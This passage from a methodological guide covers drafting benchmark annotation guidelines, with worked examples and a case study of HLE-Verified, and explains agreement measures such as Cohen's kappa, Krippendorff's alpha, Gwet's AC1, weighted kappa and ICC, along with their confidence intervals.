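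The next step is to find where reviewers disagree. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two native speakers sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety into categories and chose the same category for only 51.1%. The three most common kinds of disagreement all involved a catch-all category and accounted for 244 of the 489 disputed posts. The obvious first revision is to clarify what belongs in that category, but that would not resolve every disagreement. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which random labelling scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, was 0.378 for all posts and still only 0.514 without the catch-all category.

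Some labelling problems need a remedy other than a new rule in the guidelines. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These often need different remedies, even when the resulting labels look alike. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for enthymemes, arguments that leave something unstated. One annotator made errors particularly towards the end of each set, which suggests fatigue or overload. The researchers left that person out of the final phase, as clearer guidelines would have helped little.

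Researchers can also decide too soon that a guideline is clear. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its guideline after a pilot of about 50 samples, then had five people label each item. The five people gave five different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper took as evidence that the remaining disagreements were not due to unclear instructions. This is weak evidence, because an unclear rule usually has two plausible readings, which would split five people three to two rather than produce five different labels.

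Revisions can cause new errors too. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model revised a guideline for marking diseases in medical texts. One type of mismatch fell from 7 cases to 1 in a set of ten documents, but the revision led to some new false positives. *DiZiNER* (2026), which has models label texts and rewrite the instructions based on their disagreements, tells the rewriting model to look for general principles instead of patching individual cases. The builder needs to test any revised guideline on items that were not used to revise it.

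A new annotator can help reveal gaps in a draft guideline, because people who have argued over it for weeks know what it was supposed to mean even where the text is unclear. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined in the third round, and agreement on whether a text contained stigma fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators. The newcomer might have had unusual views, but a benchmark builder who sees such a result should suspect that the written guideline is incomplete.

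*PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of research abstracts on prion disease, combines most of these practices. Two annotators started with a pilot of 20 abstracts and used their disagreements to write the guideline. They then labelled another 247 abstracts separately, refining the guideline as they went. Finally, both labelled 70 new abstracts independently and measured their agreement before discussing any differences. Those 70 became the test set, so the labels used to score models came from the most settled version of the guideline. The labels on the 247 training abstracts may be less consistent because the guideline was still changing.

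Once the builder freezes the guideline, any later change should get a version number, and reviewers may have to relabel earlier items. *EvidenceOutcomes* records that annotators used version 1 for 360 abstracts and version 2 for another 140, so users can check whether the labels differ between the two sets.

### One question in two drafts

A hypothetical benchmark contains questions from school and university courses. In the first draft of its guideline, reviewers must answer, "Is the question ambiguous?" An engineer and a mathematician try the draft on three items.

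The first item is "What is log 100?" The engineer takes "log" to mean base 10, answers 2 and sees no problem. The mathematician usually reads "log" as the natural logarithm, which gives about 4.6, and calls the question ambiguous.

The second is "At what temperature does water boil?" The engineer calls this ambiguous because it doesn't mention pressure, but the mathematician thinks the author obviously wants 100°C.

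The third is "Ann saw the man with the telescope. How many people does this sentence mention?" The mathematician points out that either person could have the telescope. The engineer replies that the answer is two in both cases.

The reviewers disagree on all three items because the draft doesn't specify which conventions apply, how much a question may leave unstated, or whether an ambiguity matters if it doesn't affect the answer.

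*IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a description of a research method as unready if two competent people could implement materially different versions of the method and nothing shows which one the author intended. Routine settings may be left unspecified. When two graduate-level annotators independently labelled descriptions as ready or not, kappa was 0.84 for real gaps and 0.92 for artificial ones.

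The second draft of our guideline uses the same idea:

1. Without looking at the answer key, write down how you read the question and what you would answer.
2. Look for another reading that fits the wording. Check the attached list of notation with more than one common meaning, which includes "log". Assume standard conditions, such as normal atmospheric pressure, unless the question specifies others.
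3. If another reading gives a different answer, label the question "ambiguous" and record both answers. Otherwise, label it "clear".
4. If you don't know whether both readings are acceptable in the subject, label it "uncertain" and name the kind of expert who could decide.

Both reviewers should now call the logarithm question ambiguous and the other two clear. They also have to record the competing answers, which an adjudicator can check and the author can use to repair the item, here by writing "log₁₀". The list in step 2 will be incomplete at first, so each pilot should add to it.

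The second draft also has reviewers judge something narrower. The telescope sentence is ambiguous, which would matter to researchers studying clear writing. But if a project only needs questions with one acceptable answer, "clear" is the right label.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

The second draft tells reviewers to apply the builder's idea of ambiguity instead of their own. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *prescriptive* for guidelines like this, which set out one view for every annotator to apply. Under a *descriptive* guideline, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like survey answers.

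The same post can correctly receive different labels under descriptive and prescriptive guidelines, because annotators are answering different questions. For example, a hypothetical post might viciously insult landlords. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators say whether they personally find the post hateful, and many would say yes. A prescriptive guideline might instead define hate speech as abuse directed at a protected group, such as women. Landlords are not a protected group, so the answer would be no.

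Röttger and colleagues compared descriptive and prescriptive questions in a test with 60 crowd workers and 200 Twitter posts. They gave one group of 20 a descriptive question and another a prescriptive question with detailed criteria. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
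| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed criteria greatly increased agreement, while the short definition did no better than asking annotators for their opinions. Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary posts. Still, the result suggests that a one-sentence definition is not enough to make people apply the same standard.

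A prescriptive guideline makes most sense when someone needs one specific behaviour. For example, a social media company has to apply its own content policy whether or not its moderators agree with it. Disagreement between annotators also becomes useful for quality control, because it means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate. Outsiders can challenge the view that annotators must apply, since it is written down. However, whoever chooses that view may ignore minority opinions, and even a long guideline will leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgment.

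Descriptive guidelines are better for finding out what different people think. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate comments as toxic. A prescriptive guideline would have hidden that difference. But a descriptive project needs a suitable sample of people, perhaps dozens or hundreds per item, and it is hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless mistake. Reducing the labels to a majority vote also makes little sense, because it discards the range of opinions the project was meant to collect.

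Most benchmark answer keys need prescriptive guidelines, because the grader has to mark every response by the same standard. Descriptive guidelines suit questions of taste, such as which of two app screens looks better. If the builder doesn't choose between the two, annotators tend to use their own opinions, as the control group seems to have done, and the builder may mistake those opinions for a shared standard.

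The exact question matters even when a rule depends only on observable features. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed people pictures of meals. One group said whether each meal had certain features, such as high sugar content, and the researchers counted any of these as breaking a school meal policy. Another group read the policy and said directly whether the meal broke it. Each group had 20 people per picture, and their judgments differed significantly for 37.8% of the 2,000 meals. People were generally less likely to report a violation when the question was about the rule. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the labels from the first group "descriptive", but they mean factual judgments, not personal opinions.)

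The effect was much weaker for online comments, where 3.5% of items differed significantly. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce that many. But the meal results suggest that a benchmark builder shouldn't ask reviewers whether a question "omits any information" and then discard every item that gets a yes. A builder who wants to know whether the omission makes the item unfair should put that question in the guidelines.

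### HLE-Verified as a worked case

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult academic questions. For *HLE-Verified*, researchers at Alibaba had experts check and repair the benchmark under a guideline that defines validity separately for each part of an item:

- The problem is valid if it is consistent and gives enough information for a unique or properly qualified solution. Any assumptions must be stated or standard in the field.
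- The answer is valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units and format.
- The rationale (the worked solution) is valid if its reasoning is sound and agrees with the answer.

Outside experts first judged each part and wrote short notes. Several AI models also attempted the questions, with eight tries each, and reviewers used the results to spot suspicious items. Internal experts then decided whether to accept each item. They needed positive grounds to do so, and finding no fault was not enough. They accepted 668 items without changes at this stage.

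The second stage dealt with items that seemed repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, working through the problem, the solution and the answer in that order. They could not change what an item was meant to test. Models generated further repairs, and internal experts chose from or combined the proposals. The experts put items they still couldn't settle in an uncertain group.

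| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The guideline lists 19 types of defect, with 5 for problems, 10 for rationales and 4 for answers. For example, a problem might omit a necessary condition, a rationale might be circular, and an answer might cover only some of the required cases. In the revised group, plain wrong answers were the most common answer defect in every subject.

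Some of the categories are harder to apply than they look. In one computer science item, a draft model proposes text, a target model accepts or rejects it, and the task is to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because hardware can introduce small numerical differences. The reviewers labelled this incorrect and changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. But an engineer might defend the original answer, so the question could count as ambiguous under the two-reading test in the previous example.

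The meaning of one category also seems to have changed. The guideline defines the third type of rationale defect as a step that contradicts established facts, but the statistics describe it as missing information or incomplete structure. Anyone using those counts would need to know which definition the reviewers applied. *HLE-Verified* also doesn't report how often reviewers agreed, so we can't tell how reliably they used the 19 types.

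Models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose problem or answer had been corrected. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the corrected items. If its results on the other items stayed the same, corrected items made up about 26% of the total (9.95 ÷ 38.04). Reviewers revised 45.7% of items, so many of the revisions probably changed only the rationale, which graders don't use.

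Higher scores do not prove that the new keys are right, because models helped propose the repairs. If the experts accepted models' answers too readily, scores would rise even where those answers were wrong. The experts had the final say, which reduces this risk, but a stronger test would have new experts solve a sample of the repaired items without seeing either the old or the new key.

The "uncertain" label makes the results easier to interpret. Among the items not accepted at the first stage, reviewers judged more than 92% of mathematics problems valid, compared with 30% of physics problems. They marked at least two-thirds of those physics problems uncertain and only a few per cent definitely invalid. If the only labels had been "valid" and "invalid", physics would have appeared to contain many bad questions.

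Each uncertain item also has a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so a later team knows whom to ask. Users can calculate scores with and without these items to see how much they affect the results.

The "uncertain" label covers both items that experts examined and could not settle and items from fields outside the project's main expertise. Many in the second group may be good. Leaving out all uncertain items also changes what the exam covers, because they are more common in some subjects than others.

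### What researchers report about their guidelines

Readers often can't judge annotation guidelines because authors don't release them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at major language-processing venues. Authors described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but they released guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned training for 18.7%.

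The researchers tested the extraction method on 72 tasks that people had labelled by hand, at a cost of about €6,300 in staff time. The best model agreed with the final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. But the availability of a guideline was one of the harder details for human readers to agree on, so the 34.1% is approximate. The figure for the whole field may be lower because the search favoured papers that emphasize human annotation. Authors who don't mention training may still have provided it.

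Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Reporting kept improving after that, but more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no sign that the checklist had immediately improved reporting by a substantial amount, although many authors may have already adopted the practices it asks for. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used people to build datasets.

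Klie and colleagues found similar gaps in an earlier study of 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. They rated quality management as good or excellent in most cases but subpar in 30%. Authors rarely mentioned pilot studies, annotator training or repeated rounds of revision.

These omissions make it hard to interpret a benchmark's claims. If a builder reports that reviewers removed "ambiguous" questions but doesn't publish the guideline, users can't tell whether the reviewers relied on instinct or applied something like the second draft above.

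### Do detailed guidelines only buy agreement?

Some researchers think that detailed guidelines do more harm than good. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that such guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force annotators to make choices they may not believe. One of their examples, from a 2002 guideline for labelling relationships in text, is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky has come "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital. The guideline treats geographic relations as fixed, so annotators had to label her as located in the capital, even though a natural reading is that she has left it. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism, describing a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat human disagreement as noise and lose the information in it.

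In the enthymeme project, agreement between annotators rose most sharply after the researchers restricted which content counted as controversial. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is about 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.018 in the first set of texts to 0.454 in the third. The restriction may not explain the whole improvement, because the annotators had also had more practice by then and each set contained different texts. Any improvement that did result from the restriction reflects agreement on a narrower question.

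*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) cites 2023 work by Lee and colleagues showing that tailored guidelines can raise agreement within a team while making the labels of different research groups diverge. Two groups could therefore each report excellent reliability while meaning different things by the same label.

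The objection is right about guidelines that force a doubtful case into a definite category, but less convincing against guidelines that let reviewers set such cases aside. A benchmark of questions with one correct answer has to exclude questions with several, and a precise rule for doing so is an advantage. The builder should report how many items the rule removed and claim only what the remaining items can support. For example, a benchmark without ambiguous questions can't measure how well a model handles ambiguity.

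If the builder wants a range of opinions, a descriptive guideline works better than a vague one. Labels collected under a vague guideline mix differences of opinion with misunderstandings, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

Annotators can agree on a label for different reasons, even when agreement is high. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, had two annotators record which of 12 written criteria applied to each sentence, without seeing the final labels "subjective" and "objective". The researchers then converted the criteria into those labels. Across two batches of 100 sentences, agreement (alpha) was 0.46 and 0.58 for the labels but only 0.29 and 0.39 for the criteria. Agreeing on 12 criteria is harder than agreeing on two labels, but in most cases where the annotators chose different criteria, the final label was still the same.

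Recording the criteria shows the builder which rules cause problems, but it takes longer. These annotators needed about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for a pair who gave only labels. A builder could save time by asking for criteria only during the pilot.

Harvey and colleagues argue that builders should check validity separately from agreement. For our ambiguity guideline, the builder could give a sample of questions that reviewers labelled "clear" to experts who have never seen the guideline. If those experts reached different answers and could defend them, the reviewers would have agreed because the guideline's test for ambiguity was too narrow.

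## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Benchmark builders usually report a single number, most often Cohen's kappa, for how consistently their reviewers labelled items. There are several such measures, and for the same labels one can be close to 1 while another is below 0.

Two hypothetical sets of labels show how this happens. In each set, two reviewers independently label 100 items "valid" or "flawed" and agree on 90. The agreed labels are half "valid" and half "flawed" in the balanced set, but all "valid" in the skewed set.

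| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say valid | 45 | 90 |
| Both say flawed | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first reviewer says flawed | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reviewer says flawed | 5 | 5 |

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that both reviewers label the same way, or the average of that share over all pairs if there are more than two reviewers. Here it is 90% in both sets. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two people who label at random and each call half the items flawed will agree on about half of them. If each calls only 5% flawed, they will agree on about 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²), slightly more than the reviewers' 90% in the skewed set.

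Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement, *O*, with the agreement expected from chance, *E*:

coefficient = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the reviewers do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse. As Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement*, *E* is not observed directly. It is calculated from an assumption about how people would label if they ignored the items, and the measures differ mainly in that assumption.

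Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two reviewers who label the same items with unordered categories. His formula assumes random labellers who each keep their own rates. If one reviewer calls a share *p* of the items flawed and the other a share *q*, then:

*E* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

In the balanced set, each reviewer calls 50% of items flawed, so *E* is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the skewed set, each calls 5% flawed, so *E* is 0.905 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

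### More reviewers and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa allows any number of reviewers, as long as every item has the same number of labels. Different people can label different items, which suits projects that share the work among a large pool. Suppose *r* reviewers label an item and *v* of them say "valid". The item's agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that match:

[*v*(*v* − 1) + (*r* − *v*)(*r* − *v* − 1)] / [*r*(*r* − 1)]

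With three reviewers, this is 1 for a unanimous item and 1/3 for a two-to-one split. *O* is the average over all items, so three reviewers who were unanimous on 85 items and split on 15 would have an *O* of 90%. *E* is the agreement expected if everyone labelled at random at the same overall rates. If a share *p* of all labels is "flawed", *E* is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Krippendorff's alpha also pools everyone's labels, but compares disagreements instead of agreements:

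alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short version for two reviewers and two labels. If the reviewers disagree on *d* items and give *n* labels in all, of which *n*₀ are "valid" and *n*₁ "flawed", then:

alpha = 1 − (*n* − 1)*d* / (*n*₀*n*₁)

The balanced set has 100 labels of each kind, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 10)/(100 × 100) = 0.80. The skewed set has 190 "valid" labels and 10 "flawed" ones, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 10)/(190 × 10), or about −0.05.

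Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle missing labels. The full formula compares whatever labels each item has and drops any item with only one. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers label 12 items on a scale of 1 to 5 but leave out 7 of the 48 possible labels. Alpha is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally and 0.85 if larger differences count more, because many of the disagreements were between neighbouring values. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure for this kind of work. Alpha can still mislead if reviewers skip the hardest items, because only the easier ones are left to compare.

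For two reviewers with complete labels, alpha is nearly equivalent to Cohen's kappa if both use each label at similar rates, but not if one is much stricter. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, describes the two as equivalent without that condition. Suppose one reviewer calls 50 of 100 items flawed, and the other calls only 10 of those 50 flawed and none of the rest. They agree on 60 items. Kappa is 0.20 but alpha is only 0.05, because kappa's baseline for chance agreement includes the difference in strictness. If a benchmark builder wants interchangeable reviewers, that difference should lower the score, which is a reason to prefer alpha.

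### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 as what *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, calls a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. It works for two or more reviewers and allows missing labels. The model behind it supposes that reviewers guess on some items and judge the rest properly. The formula estimates the amount of guessing from the mix of labels, on the view that an even mix suggests a lot of guessing and a lopsided one very little. For two labels, with *p* again the overall share of "flawed" labels:

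*E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The chance agreement used in AC1 cannot exceed 0.50. In the balanced set it is 0.50, so AC1 and kappa are both 0.80. In the skewed set it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

A simpler option is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, which fixes *E* at 0.50 for two labels, whatever the reviewers did.

| Measure | *E*, balanced set | Result | *E*, skewed set | Result |
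|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | none | 90% | none | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.89 |

### The kappa paradox

Two reviewers who agree on nine items in ten get a kappa below zero, a skewed result that researchers call the "kappa paradox". Under Cohen's assumption, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so the reviewers can exceed chance by at most 9.5 percentage points. With ten disagreements in 100 items, their agreement is 90%, slightly below the level expected by chance.

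Supporters of AC1 think kappa overestimates chance agreement. If a benchmark is mostly sound, careful reviewers will call most items valid because the items are valid, yet Cohen's formula treats nearly all of this agreement as chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, reports Gwet's view that chance agreement should not exceed 50%. For one diagnosis, where pairs of clinicians agreed on at least 88% of cases, the lowest kappa was 0.565 and the corresponding AC1 was 0.757. The study favours AC1 because it stays closer to the percentage of cases on which clinicians agreed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also presents AC1 as a way around the paradox of high agreement with low kappa.

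Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that the two coefficients measure different things. If percent agreement stays the same while the labels become more unevenly distributed across categories, kappa falls and AC1 rises. When two reviewers' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0 but AC1 can be well above 0.

This second point is a serious problem for AC1. Suppose two people each label a random 5% of items as flawed without reading them. On average they agree on 90.5% of items. Their kappa is about 0, but their AC1 is about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the reviewers in the skewed set, who did read the items.

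Kappa has a problem too, because it can change when the reviewers' skill does not. Suppose that each reviewer independently catches 90% of flawed items and wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. Their expected results depend heavily on how many items are flawed:

| Share of items flawed | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.88 |

It is therefore a mistake to compare kappas or AC1s between benchmarks with very different shares of flawed items. But a lopsided mix doesn't reduce kappa to zero on its own. These reviewers still reach 0.41 when only 5% of items are flawed, because they usually catch the same ones. In a set of 100 such items, there is only about a 1% chance that they would agree on no flawed items at all. The reviewers in the skewed set agreed on none, and their low kappa reflects this.

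Reporting agreement separately for each label is clearer, as Menzner and Leidner recommend. If both reviewers call *F* items flawed and they disagree on *D* items, agreement on flaws is 2*F* / (2*F* + *D*). This is the chance that when one reviewer calls an item flawed, the other does too. Agreement on flaws is 90% in the balanced set and 0% in the skewed set, where agreement on "valid" is 95%.

*BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly these results with real reviewers. Physicians wrote answers to medical questions from Bangladeshi Facebook groups, and two other physicians then rated each of 2,000 answers as adequate or inadequate. Both approved 1,804, both rejected 4, and they disagreed on the other 192. Agreement was 90.4%, kappa was −0.011 and AC1 was 0.894.

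Ahmed and colleagues call kappa uninformative for such lopsided labels, and they don't claim high agreement beyond chance. They kept only the answers that both physicians approved, which they consider a conservative rule regardless of the value of kappa.

However, the low kappa does show that the two sets of ratings overlapped in their rejections no more than chance would predict. Each set rejected 5% of the answers. If those rejections had fallen at random, about 5 answers would have had two (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05), and the actual number was 4. If 2% of the answers had been flawed and each physician had independently caught 60% of those, about 14 answers would have had two rejections. So either almost all the answers were good or the physicians rarely caught the bad ones, and AC1 would be high in both cases.

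Builders should choose a coefficient that suits their purpose. AC1 and percent agreement are reasonable ways to describe how often a second reviewer would give the same label. But most benchmark review is meant to find flawed items, and for that purpose a kappa near zero is a warning sign even when AC1 is high. In that case, the builder could give both reviewers a separate batch that contains known flaws.

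### Severity scores and other numbers

Apart from the version of alpha that counts the size of a difference, the measures so far treat any two different labels as a complete disagreement. This is too harsh for ordered scales such as the 0-to-3 severity score in SWE-bench Verified, where a 0 and a 1 both mean that the item is acceptable. Suppose the reviewers of the balanced set had used that scale, with 0 or 1 for "valid" and 2 or 3 for "flawed":

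| First reviewer | Second gives 0 | Second gives 1 | Second gives 2 | Second gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The reviewers still agree on valid or flawed for 90 items but give the same score to only 70. Ordinary kappa on the four scores is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A common choice is quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026), a study that maps data types in software to a privacy vocabulary, uses for its severity-aware scores. If two scores are *k* steps apart on a four-point scale, the credit is:

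credit = 1 − (*k*/3)²

An exact match therefore gets a credit of 1, a one-step difference 0.89, a two-step difference 0.56, and a three-step difference (0 against 3) gets 0. In the example, the average credit is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.89 = 0.967. The average expected by chance is 0.722, because random labellers would also have many near misses. Weighted kappa is (0.967 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = 0.88.

If the ten items on which the reviewers split between valid and flawed had scores of 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, ordinary kappa would hardly change, at 0.59, but weighted kappa would drop to 0.62. With linear weights, where the credit is 1 − *k*/3, the original table gives a weighted kappa of 0.76 instead of 0.88, so a report should state which weights it used.

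Quadratic weights can overstate agreement between reviewers when an important cut-off falls in the middle of the scale. In SWE-bench Verified, the difference between a 1 and a 2 decided whether an item stayed in the benchmark, but quadratic weights treat it the same as the difference between a 0 and a 1, which didn't affect the decision. Benchmark builders who use a cut-off should also calculate agreement on the final decision.

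Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. In a study by Ahmed and colleagues, two physicians graded models' answers on a five-level scale. They gave the same grade to 62.5% of responses and were within one level on 93.8%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. One of the eight models had average marks between 1% and 6%, and including such obvious failures makes a high weighted kappa easier to reach. A high value is harder to reach when nearly all ratings are good. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reports AC2, the version of AC1 for weighted labels, because its quality ratings clustered near the top of a five-point scale.

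The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, suits true numeric ratings, such as estimates of how many minutes a repair would take. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items:

ICC = *V*(items) / [*V*(items) + *V*(reviewers) + *V*(error)]

Each *V* is a variance, a measure of spread. *V*(reviewers) is large if some reviewers give higher scores than others on average, and *V*(error) covers the remaining inconsistency. In the severity table, *V*(items) is about 1.11, *V*(reviewers) is zero because both reviewers have the same average, and *V*(error) is about 0.15. The ICC is 0.88, the same as kappa with quadratic weights.

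James lists six versions of the ICC, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Some leave out *V*(reviewers) and measure only consistency. If one reviewer gives equal numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s and the other always scores one point higher, a consistency ICC is 1 even though they never give the same score, while the formula above gives about 0.57. Other versions measure the reliability of several reviewers' average score instead of a single reviewer's score. For the severity table, this raises the ICC from 0.88 to 0.94, but 0.94 is the right figure only if the benchmark uses the average.

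The ICC does not model random labelling, but it needs variation between items. If we code "valid" as 0 and "flawed" as 1, it gives 0.80 for the balanced set and −0.05 for the skewed one, as kappa does.

| Measure | Reviewers | Missing labels | Type of label | What it assumes about chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses available pairs | Categories | Nothing |
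| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Categories, or ordered with weights | Each reviewer labels at random at their own rates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | No | Categories | All reviewers label at random at the same rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Categories, ordered or numeric | Labels are random draws from the pooled labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Categories; AC2 for ordered | Reviewers guess less when labels are lopsided |
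| ICC | Two or more | Some versions | Numeric | No random labelling; it compares variances |

### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from a sample of items is only an estimate. For kappa, a rough standard error is:

√[*O*(1 − *O*) / *N*] / (1 − *E*)

Here *N* is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For reviewers who agree at the same rates as in the balanced set:

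| Items both reviewers label | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

With 50 items, a kappa of 0.80 reflects only five disagreements, and two or three more or fewer would change it considerably. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many items. Kappa is also less precise than percent agreement because its formula divides by 1 − *E*, where *E* is the agreement expected by chance. For 50 items, the margin of error is about 8 points for percent agreement but 0.17 for kappa.

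In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people decided whether articles were about uncertainty over economic policy, and each pair labelled a different set of 40. One pair had a kappa of 0.47 (interval 0.16 to 0.73), and the other two had 0.83 and 0.90. For all 120 articles together, kappa was 0.74 (interval 0.60 to 0.85). Both members of the first pair agreed well with the third person, so their low agreement may be due to harder articles rather than a weak annotator.

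Researchers sometimes calculate the sample size in advance, but a sample large enough to test whether kappa exceeds a chosen value may be too small to estimate kappa precisely. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee replacements, used 59 as the sample size for testing kappa against a value of 0.50. If kappa came out at 0.80 in a balanced sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.95.

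The simple formula works poorly when kappa is close to 1 or a label is rare. A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples of items from the data, with replacement, recalculates the coefficient for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Hughes (2021) describes free software for this in *krippendorffsalpha*. Researchers also need to check which formula their software uses. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which the statistics program SPSS has included, is invalid for confidence intervals.

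The bootstrap should resample whole items, even if each contains many labels. Qian and colleagues had two accountants check 4,213 numbers in 131 items, and numbers from the same table tend to be right or wrong together. Qian and colleagues resampled items to get intervals for their error rates but gave none for kappa. Even a correct interval from resampling items wouldn't show how well two other accountants would have agreed.

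### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe kappa values with words such as "substantial", using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the scale and notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged it was arbitrary but recommended it as a guide. They did not base the cut-offs on how much harm wrong labels cause.

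The last column shows what each band means for a benchmark by giving each reviewer's error rate at the bottom of the band. It assumes that half the items are flawed and that two equally good reviewers make independent errors. If each is wrong on a share *w* of items, kappa is (1 − 2*w*)².

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's word | Each reviewer's error rate at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
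| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 50% |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 27% |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 18% |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 11% |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 5% |

"Substantial" agreement can therefore mean that a single reviewer gets one label in nine wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a first screening, especially if other reviewers check the results. Labels with that many errors would make a poor answer key, because even a perfect model would score only about 89%.

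Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* sets a stricter standard. It advises researchers to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are also conventions. The balanced set just meets the 0.80 threshold, but with 100 items the interval extends well into the tentative range.

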